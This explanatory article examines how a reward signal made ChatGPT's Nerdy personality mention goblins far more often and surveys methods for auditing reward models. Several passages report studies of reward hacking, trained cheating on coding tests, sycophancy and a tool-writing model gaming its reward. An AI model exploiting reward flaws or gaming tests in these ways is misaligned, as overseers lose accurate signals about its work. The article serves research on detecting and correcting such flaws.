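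A small reward advantage for goblins could have had a large effect. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that goblin mentions in Nerdy responses rose by 3,881.4% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, a factor of about 40. By the formula for the best possible policy, a reward gap of 0.37 is enough to make a rare word 40 times as common when β is 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only 59% of raters would prefer the answer with the goblin at that gap. OpenAI hasn't published its β or said whether it trains this way, so the calculation shows only that a fortyfold rise is compatible with a slight preference.

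It is also unclear whether the word "goblin" itself raised the scores. Of two answers to the same task, the one that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. OpenAI could have checked by removing the word and scoring the answer again. Either way, the policy would probably learn to use the word more, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that did not raise its score.

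The reward also doesn't explain where the first goblins came from. This kind of training makes the policy more likely to repeat things it already writes, so the word had to occur occasionally before any reward could make it common. OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT instead of clustering in the Nerdy personality. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, finds this reasonable but not enough, because internet culture could have supplied the vocabulary. The two explanations are compatible, since the reward could have amplified words that came from the internet. Gizmodo reports that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year, which means the first sightings came months before GPT-5.1, and OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started before it first measured it.

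### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in place. To check whether the habit was spreading to other responses, it tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which is consistent with most goblins appearing in Nerdy responses. For example, if mentions rose from 100 to 1,000 per million answers with the prompt and from 1 to 10 without it, both rates would have risen tenfold, but mentions would still be a hundred times as common with the prompt.

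Some spread is expected, because a system prompt is just more input text. The same weights produce the answer whichever personality the user picks, so a change to them that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others.

In the models that the public used, though, growth was very uneven. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* also describes the chart, which covers all the personalities.

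| Personality | Change in goblin mentions, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | Slightly down | Below 1 |

Mentions of goblins rose about 40-fold in Nerdy responses and by less than two thirds in default ones. OpenAI doesn't explain how this fits with its finding about training. The samples it tracked came from one stage of training, and later stages may have suppressed the habit in ordinary answers. The prompts in those samples may also have differed from what users type. The order of the personalities suggests that the habit spread most to the styles closest to Nerdy.

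Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced this kind of spread on purpose. They trained two small open models to mention goblins in answers to all sorts of questions, using one of 15 system prompts at a time, then tested each trained model under the other prompts. Their measure of containment is

narrowness = mention rate under the training prompt − average mention rate under the other prompts

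After training under a playful prompt, narrowness was 61.9 percentage points, so the goblin habit was mostly confined to that prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", goblins appeared under nearly every prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. On this account, training under a prompt that elicits something close to the default persona changes that persona, so the habit spreads. They repeated the experiment with sycophancy, shortened reasoning and cheating on coding tests, for a total of 120 trained models. Habits were more contained when the training prompt's internal representation was further from the default one, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

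Earlier training also affected narrowness. When the researchers first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt and then repeated the training under other prompts, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8. This drop is not very striking, since the first round had presumably already spread goblins everywhere. In a better test, they used ordinary web text to train a model to answer under the playful prompt as it would by default. Sycophancy that the model later learned under the playful prompt spread widely, with narrowness down from 26.0 to 5.6. For goblins, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3.

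If these results carry over to ChatGPT, a reward given only under the Nerdy prompt should have spread goblins to other prompts a little, and training on goblin-filled answers under the default prompt should have spread them a lot. The results may not carry over, because the models had 4 and 8 billion parameters and the goblin training had them imitate examples without a reward.

A rewarded habit can also spread within a single task. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write small software tools. Early on, tools with several helper functions passed more tests and earned more reward. By the sixth training step, the model was writing elaborate helpers everywhere, and the function name it declared for a tool no longer matched any function in the code. The fault was hard to detect from the total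 reward, because the same style had accompanied correct answers a few steps earlier, but a separate count of mismatched names revealed it.

### Into the next model's training data

OpenAI thinks a loop between training stages strengthened the model's habit of mentioning goblins. The reward favoured playful answers, and some of these contained goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often in later training answers. OpenAI then reused some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. This made the model even more likely to mention goblins, this time without any reward for doing so. Anyone who builds preference pairs from such answers would also carry the habit into the next reward model's training data.

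OpenAI's evidence for the loop comes from a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. It doesn't report what share of the data these examples made up, whether they still had the Nerdy prompt attached, or what happens when a model trains without them. A small share might be enough to spread the habit. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examined why language models write so many stories about the same few characters, including a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Only about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the later training stages of the open model OLMo 3 contained any of 11 telltale words, yet stories of this type had an outsized influence on what the model wrote.

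OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 dropped sharply. Much of that drop required no change to the model. If Nerdy produced two thirds of the mentions and its users moved to other personalities, removing its prompt alone would cut mentions by about two thirds. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, which is the best evidence in the account that the habit no longer depended on the prompt.

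For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo notes that the instruction appeared twice in the same prompt. PC Gamer calls it a band-aid that leaves the root cause alone, which is fair for GPT-5.5 but overlooks the changes to the reward and the data for later models. Zhao and colleagues show how far an instruction can counteract training. They took a small model that accepted no harmful requests and trained it to accept them, after which it accepted all of them. Adding a system prompt that told it to refuse reduced this to 26.2%.

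They also tested whether a training penalty that preserves a chosen persona could prevent a habit from spreading. In reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty cut the rate at which models exploited flaws in their reward from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the models kept their gains in accuracy. Nobody has reported trying it on a model of ChatGPT's size.

The filter on creature words works only if somebody knows which words to filter. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI caught this habit because it involved a single noun that anyone could search for. A reward that nudged a model towards certain formatting, or towards one way of framing an ambiguous question, would leave nothing so easy to find. The essay's point about searching is sound, but it has no data for its further claim that such leaks are probably much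 more common than the ones people notice, and data would be hard to get. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that companies may learn of an unwanted habit only months after it enters training. About four months passed between the first count of goblins and the discovery of the cause, even though OpenAI had a word to search for the whole time.

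### What the reward was made of

OpenAI attributes the problem to a "reward signal" but doesn't say how it built the signal. Particle.news calls it a reward model, and Riedl describes people giving feedback on the quality of responses. OpenAI's account doesn't support either description, though either may be right. The signal could equally have come from a language model that graded answers against a written description of the Nerdy style, without human raters.

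The reward gave higher scores to playful answers that mentioned goblins, a finer distinction than its stated aim required, but this doesn't show that the reward model departed from its raters. If raters had compared playful answers and shown no preference for goblins, the reward model would have drawn a distinction they never made, as the public reward models did. But the raters may have enjoyed the goblins and kept choosing them, in which case the reward model learned the preference from their labels.

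Even when a reward model was certainly involved, it can be hard to tell whether the model or its raters drew the distinction. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an earlier accident at OpenAI, in which Paul Christiano's team trained a language model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The language model learned to steer text towards a wedding party, whatever the prompt. The suggested cause is that raters had consistently judged wedding stories to be very positive. If that guess is right, the raters drew the distinction themselves, and training took it further than any of them had considered.

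Something similar may have happened with the goblins, whether people or a model did the scoring. OpenAI says that one "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, and many raters might agree. But a rater who judges one pair of answers sees only those answers, and the complaint was about goblins recurring across many conversations. A reward that scores each answer separately cannot penalize that repetition, so it could match people's opinion of every answer and still produce a chatbot that they find tiresome.

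## Checking a learned distinction against what people want

OpenAI knew to search for goblins because users had complained about them. Most audits of a reward model start without such a clue, but they can still follow a fixed order. The auditor finds a candidate distinction, edits answers to confirm that it changes the score, checks whether the training labels contain it, and asks people what they prefer. The developers then keep the distinction, remove it, or write down what it should be.

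This order saves money because human judgements cost more than the earlier steps, and raters don't need to judge a quality that doesn't affect the score. It also helps developers choose a repair. If raters expressed a preference that the developers don't want, more labels from the same raters will only strengthen it, but if the labels contain no preference, a few hundred new ones may be enough.

### Editing answers to see what moves the score

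Candidate distinctions to check can come from user complaints, from pairs of answers that reward models built on different base models rank in opposite orders, or from a language model that generates possible explanations for why one answer scored higher than another. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to generate these explanations. Given a prompt and two scored answers, the model lists behaviours that might account for the difference in score, such as a more assertive tone.

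An explainer model's guess about which behaviour a reward model favours is easy to test. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the guess is right, the first answer's score should rise and the second's should fall. In the researchers' example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model, and the edit changes "can" to "should" in "You can expect around 70% accuracy". The researchers first trained the explainer to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o, then used direct preference optimization to make it favour explanations that had passed both tests over ones that hadn't.

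The evaluation covered 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed both tests. In the first method, GPT-4o picks from a fixed list of qualities.

| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o's own explanations | Best trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21.1 | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
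| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 45.3 |

Training on the test results clearly helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed. The tests are also fairly easy to pass. If any movement in the right direction counts as a pass, edits that moved scores up or down at random would pass both tests 25% of the time. An auditor should treat a fluent explanation as a guess until edits to many answers confirm it, and should check the size of the score change as well as its direction.

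Edits can also change more than the auditor intended. A language model that makes an answer more assertive may also shorten it or tidy its grammar. He and colleagues ask for minimal changes, and they cite an earlier method that corrects for such side effects by rewriting each answer twice. To check the gap of 1.56 between the insult and the danger, the auditor would write one insulting and one dangerous answer to each of several dozen prompts, matching each pair for length and tone. If the gap disappeared, something other than the type of harm had produced it.

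From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six rewarded behaviours that they consider suspect: padding, polished vocabulary, repeating the user's details back, adding related topics, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. They used GPT-5.5 to filter the candidates and reviewed its output, but they didn't ask raters whether these behaviours make answers worse. It isn't obvious that all of them do. Many people would want a forecast to include a margin of error, as long as the margin has some basis.

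### Intended features and spoilers

An auditor can also start from what the developers meant to reward. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, divide the features of an answer into targets, which the developers want the reward model to learn, and spoilers, which it may pick up by accident. They had GPT-4 Turbo check the answers in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the targets, and the 17 spoilers included eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted the reward model's scores with a regression:

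r(x, y) = α(x) + Σ βᵢ · fᵢ(x, y) + error

Here α(x) is the part of the score that depends only on the prompt, fᵢ is 1 if the answer has feature i and 0 if it doesn't, and βᵢ is the number of points associated with having that feature. Revel and colleagues call βᵢ the feature's imprint.

Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same datasets, except that one was also trained on HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 without HH-RLHF and 2.09 with it, so training on HH-RLHF apparently taught the model to reward harmlessness. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 without HH-RLHF and 0.81 with it. The model trained without HH-RLHF already rewarded eloquence, so an auditor would not find the origin of that preference in HH-RLHF.

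An imprint is only an association, because eloquent answers may be better in ways that the 19 features miss. Revel and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite about 1% of the dataset in a different tone without changing the meaning. The reward model agreed with the raters on 74% of pairs before the rewriting and 71% afterwards. Of the features they tracked, only sentiment had a statistically reliable effect, and it was small. When the chosen answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model stopped agreeing with the raters rose by 13%.

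### Readable features inside the network

Sparse autoencoders find candidates inside the network, without a list of features to start from. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that takes a hidden representation of a few thousand numbers and turns it into a much longer list made up almost entirely of zeros. It then has to rebuild the original from that list. In one common version,

z = TopK( W₁(h − b) ),  ĥ = W₂z + b

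where h is the hidden representation and ĥ is the reconstruction. TopK keeps the K largest entries of the list and sets the rest to zero, and training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Researchers call each entry of z a feature. Because only a few are active at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, and researchers name it after reading the texts that activate it most.

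*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes an early attempt to interpret a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. The experimenters extracted 32,000 features from each of six layers, removed the most promising ones one at a time and rescored the same answers. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score for web links, or raised it when the assistant admitted that it was wrong and the user was right. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a statement about the capital of France also raised its score.

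Removing these features usually closed only part of the score gap between two answers, so they don't fully explain the scores. The search also covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps. One commenter asked whether people could have found the same quirks by reading high-scoring answers and testing their guesses, and the post doesn't compare the two methods. An autoencoder may be most useful once someone has a guess to test, because it can show when an edit meant to change one quality has changed another that affects the score.

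Developers can also build the reward model out of such features from the start. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained an autoencoder on a Llama 3 model, froze it, and made the score a weighted sum of its features:

r(x, y) = Σ wᵢ · zᵢ

A developer can change how much a feature counts by changing its weight. When the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, the scores of good answers to safety prompts rose, while the scores of all other answers barely changed. Making the model readable didn't reduce its accuracy. Their 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on *RewardBench 2*, slightly above every model they compared it with.

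The feature names are less trustworthy than the arithmetic because GPT-4o wrote them. GPT-4o describes one feature as concerning communication, privacy and ethical considerations. That feature's example texts include a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, which fits the description, and a routine offer to answer further questions, which has nothing to do with ethics. A developer who raised the feature's weight to encourage ethical answers might get more answers that end with a polite offer of help.

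### Looking for the distinction in the labels

Once an auditor knows that a quality moves the score, they can check whether raters expressed a preference about it, sometimes just by counting. A commenter on the autoencoder post searched the HH-RLHF training data for web links. In 940 pairs only the rejected answer had one, and in 199 only the chosen answer did. Raters chose the answer without a link in 83% of these pairs, so the reward model could easily have learned from them to score links lower. The raters may have had good reasons, since early chatbots often invented links, but a model that has learned to score links lower in general will do the same to real ones. "I don't know" appeared only in the rejected answer in 230 pairs and only in the chosen answer in 165, which is a much weaker preference.

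*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. Its method looks for qualities that differ between the two answers in a dataset's pairs, because raters can't express a preference about a quality that never differs. It then tests which of those differences predict the raters' choices.

The researchers compute an embedding for each answer, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then breaks the difference down into 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. GPT-5 describes each feature in words, and the researchers keep a description only if a second language model can use it to predict where the feature is active. They then fit a logistic regression of the raters' choices on each feature, holding the difference in length constant. The table gives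 some results from the seven datasets.

| Dataset | Quality of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
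| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's circumstances | +1 |

The results for refusals show why an auditor needs to know which datasets a reward model was trained on. Raters in HH-RLHF disliked answers that complied with violent or illegal requests, while visitors to LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, disliked refusals more than anything else. A reward model trained on both would learn a mixture of these preferences that depends on how many pairs came from each dataset, and that mixture may not match what either group wants.

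The last row is closer to an unlabelled distinction. Answers in Community Alignment often differed in whether they made the advice depend on the person's circumstances, and raters had almost no preference between the two kinds. If a reward model trained on this dataset consistently scored one kind higher, the preference would have come from somewhere other than the raters' labels.

A preference in the labels can still become a different preference in the reward model. Raters in Community Alignment strongly disliked answers that emphasised sustainability, although 75% of them described themselves as politically left or centre. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the answers had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. A reward model could instead learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant, such as in a good answer to a question about solar panels.

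The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, and their features captured on average only 67% of the improvement over chance that an ordinary reward model achieved. They also compared the features with raters' written explanations of their choices. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four inactive features.

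To check the distinction between insult and danger, the auditor would search for pairs in which one answer is insulting and the other is dangerous. The invented data contains no such pairs.

### Asking two hundred people

The auditor knows that the model scores the insult higher and that no rater ever stated that preference. To find out whether people agree with it, the auditor needs targeted pairs. Suppose there are 40 prompts, each with an insulting answer and a dangerous answer of similar length, tone and detail. The auditor recruits 200 people and has each judge one pair, so that every pair gets five judgments. The pairs cover 40 prompts because the reward model's distinction applies to a whole class of answers, and 200 votes on a single pair would show only what people think of that pair.

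People have to judge what the score is supposed to measure, for example which of the two answers would be less bad for an assistant to give. They can also say there is no difference. Suppose 110 people prefer the insulting answer, 30 prefer the dangerous one and 60 see no difference.

Of the 140 people who choose a side, 79% choose the insult, with a margin of error from roughly 72 to 85%. The model's prediction of 83% falls within that range, so for these people it was right about the direction and close on the size. But the other 60 people, 30% of everyone asked, see no difference. The reward model can't represent this because it has only one gap for each pair, and that gap depends on how the developers count those 60 people.

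| What the gap represents | Share for the insult | Reward gap | Change in the policy's odds when β is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model's guess | 83% | 1.56 | Nearly 6 million times |
| Only the people who chose | 79% | 1.30 | About 440,000 times |
| Everyone, with "no difference" as half a vote for each | 70% | 0.85 | About 4,800 times |

If the auditor had forced everyone to choose and the 60 had picked at random, the result would also have been about 70%. It would have looked like an ordinary majority, even though nearly a third of the people were indifferent. The "no difference" option prevents that mistake, but the auditor would still have to ask some people again later to tell settled indifference from the lack of an opinion.

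This result was easy to detect because the preference was strong. To have an 80% chance of telling a 60% preference from an even split, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs about 190 choices. If 30% of people see no difference, that takes about 270 people. A 55% preference would take about 780 choices. Small audits can therefore catch distinctions that most people reject, but they will miss milder disagreements.

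The pairs also have to differ in the quality that the auditor wants to test, as the audit of ArmoRM's verbosity score showed. The choice of people matters too, since 200 software engineers are a poor substitute for the general public if that is who the assistant will serve.

Another way to ask people what they want is to show them what a model has inferred about them and let them correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (*From Weights to Words*, 2026) had a language model suggest ten qualities that might matter in moral dilemmas, such as privacy and respect for tradition, and another ten for films. About 450 people took part in each of two experiments, and each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some of them also saw three inferences. One group could confirm or remove each inference, and another could change it on a five-point scale with "indifferent" in the middle.

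The suggested qualities alone predicted people's other choices more accurately than the same number of random directions in the data, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The five-point corrections added another 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Confirming and removing added 4.5 points for dilemmas but nothing for films.

People in the film experiment clearly preferred the description of their tastes that included their confirmations and removals, although it predicted their choices no better. People can like an explanation that isn't accurate, so their choices between actual answers are better evidence of whether a reward gap is right than their approval of a sentence describing it.

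### Removing a distinction

In the invented vote, the developers could reasonably keep the gap, perhaps making it smaller. Keeping it wouldn't endorse insults, since refusals still score higher than both answers. If most people had preferred the dangerous answer, or if the distinction had been something like the bonus for bold type, the developers would want to remove it.

The simplest approach changes the reward model's activations and leaves its training alone. *One Bias After Another* tests this on five reward models. To find the direction that represents hedging, for example, the researchers average the final hidden representations of answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure", do the same for answers that state the same thing directly, and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction p. They then remove whatever part of each new representation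 lies along it:

h′ = h − ⟨p, h⟩ p

As with a probe's direction, the edit changes the score only if the scoring layer gives some weight to p.

Before the edit, the models preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong answers, and adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. The edit reduced this drop in all five models. It also reduced length biases, which differed between models. The oldest model gave longer answers higher scores, and the edit lowered the rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. The developers of several newer models had tried to remove that preference and overcorrected, so those models favoured short wrong answers over long correct ones. The edit reduced this bias too. It also reduced the effect of an answer's position in a list in at least some models.

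The side effects were small. Removing the directions for length, hedging and position together lowered average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the researchers removed the length direction and used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each school mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Agreement with the user proved harder to remove. The researchers took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other problem. They also found that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models, which they count among the biases that a single direction can't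 capture.

Such a trade-off can arise when two directions overlap. Suppose the scoring layer's weights point exactly along the direction for correctness, which has a dot product of 0.6 with the direction for agreement. Removing agreement then removes 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the score difference between correct and incorrect answers. If the two directions were perpendicular, that difference would stay the same. The insult and the danger might be hard to separate for the same reason, because both are harmful and their representations probably overlap a lot.

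Developers can instead retrain the model on altered pairs. He et al. took pairs from the Skywork data and rewrote the rejected answers to include the six suspect behaviours, so that the model would learn that padding and polish don't make a worse answer better. As a control, they also trained each model on the same number of ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench, two tests of whether superficial tricks mislead a reward model.

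| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary pairs | Altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

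On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced at least 60% of the improvement for every model. On JudgeBiasBench, the altered pairs produced most of the improvement for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B. The Skywork model, which was already the most accurate, gained little from either kind of pair.

When the labels contain an unwanted preference, developers can change them. Movva and colleagues found the LMArena pairs in which one answer most clearly refused a harmful request and the other complied, then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the original labels picked the safe answer in 8.9% of the safety questions in *RewardBench 2*, where guessing would score 25%. After 1,000 swaps it scored 46.2%, and its accuracy on other subjects stayed about the same. This repair is effective and takes little work, but it replaces what LMArena visitors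 chose with what the researchers think they should have chosen. Many people would agree with the researchers about toxic content, but the swap is not evidence that they do.

### Writing the distinction down

Sometimes no single gap between two responses' scores is right. In the earlier example, rewording the question cut the share of people who chose the insult from 60% to 40%. An ordinary reward model must use the same gap for both wordings. A context-aware preference model also takes as input a description of what matters in that case, so it can score the insult 0.41 higher than the other response under one description and 0.41 lower under the other.

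Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, show where such a model can go wrong. Let Δ be the true gap between two answers and Δ̂ the model's estimate. If c is the right context and ĉ is the one that the model assumes, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the model's error when it is given the context, and the second is the error from assuming the wrong context. If a model predicted both gaps for the insult and the danger perfectly but assumed the wrong question, the first term would be 0 and the second would be 0.82. Stating the question would reduce that error, but collecting more votes on the answers wouldn't.

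To test whether models use the context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of answers in which the context alone determines which is better. For a prompt requesting an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one answer covers nutrition and history, the other covers economics, and the better one depends on the stated criterion. Without a criterion, every model scored about 50%, as intended. With a criterion, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 87%, and further training on similar examples raised that to 98.5%.

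Models can also fail to follow instructions. In another test, the researchers instructed them to give bad answers higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would almost never match the original labels, but on one dataset Llama 3 8B Instruct matched 87% of them and GPT-4 Turbo matched 31%. The specially trained model matched 29% there, and 52% on real votes from Chatbot Arena, the earlier version of LMArena. A developer who writes down a context therefore still has to check that it changes the scores.

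OpenAI has used written rules for different kinds of refusal, a subject on which raters often disagree. In 2024, Mu and colleagues at the company described a method called rule-based rewards. The rules set out which requests call for a brief refusal, which call for a gentler one, such as requests from people who mention self-harm, and which the model should simply answer. A language model then judges whether simple statements are true of each answer, for example that it apologises or that it lectures the user. A weighted sum of these judgements joins the reward model's score:

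total score = r(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

where φᵢ is the judge's estimate that statement i is true. If the developers decide that refusals should no longer apologise, they can change the rule without collecting thousands of new preference pairs.

One objection to written rules is that they leave cases open too. Suppose the developers adopt the rule that insulting people is less bad than giving information that could injure someone. The rule doesn't settle what to do about an insult that urges a crowd to attack a person, or a recipe that could cause a mild burn. The language model that applies the rule will score both anyway, and its scores may contain distinctions that neither the raters nor the people who wrote the rule considered.

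Language models also suggest, describe and check many of the distinctions in these audits, and they may share the reward model's biases. Revel and colleagues have some evidence of this. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with them both times. The raters may have made mistakes that both models avoided, or the two models may be wrong in the same way. Revel and colleagues warn that using language models to evaluate one another can become circular. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their suggested qualities may reflect the biases of the model that named them.

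Both objections are fair, but neither is a reason to leave the distinction unwritten. People can read a rule, argue about it and look for cases it doesn't cover, which is much harder to do with a gap of 1.56 inside a network. The developers can turn the difficult cases into new targeted pairs, have people judge them without seeing the language model's verdicts, and compare the two sets of verdicts. They can then add a sentence to the rule or correct the judge where the verdicts differ.
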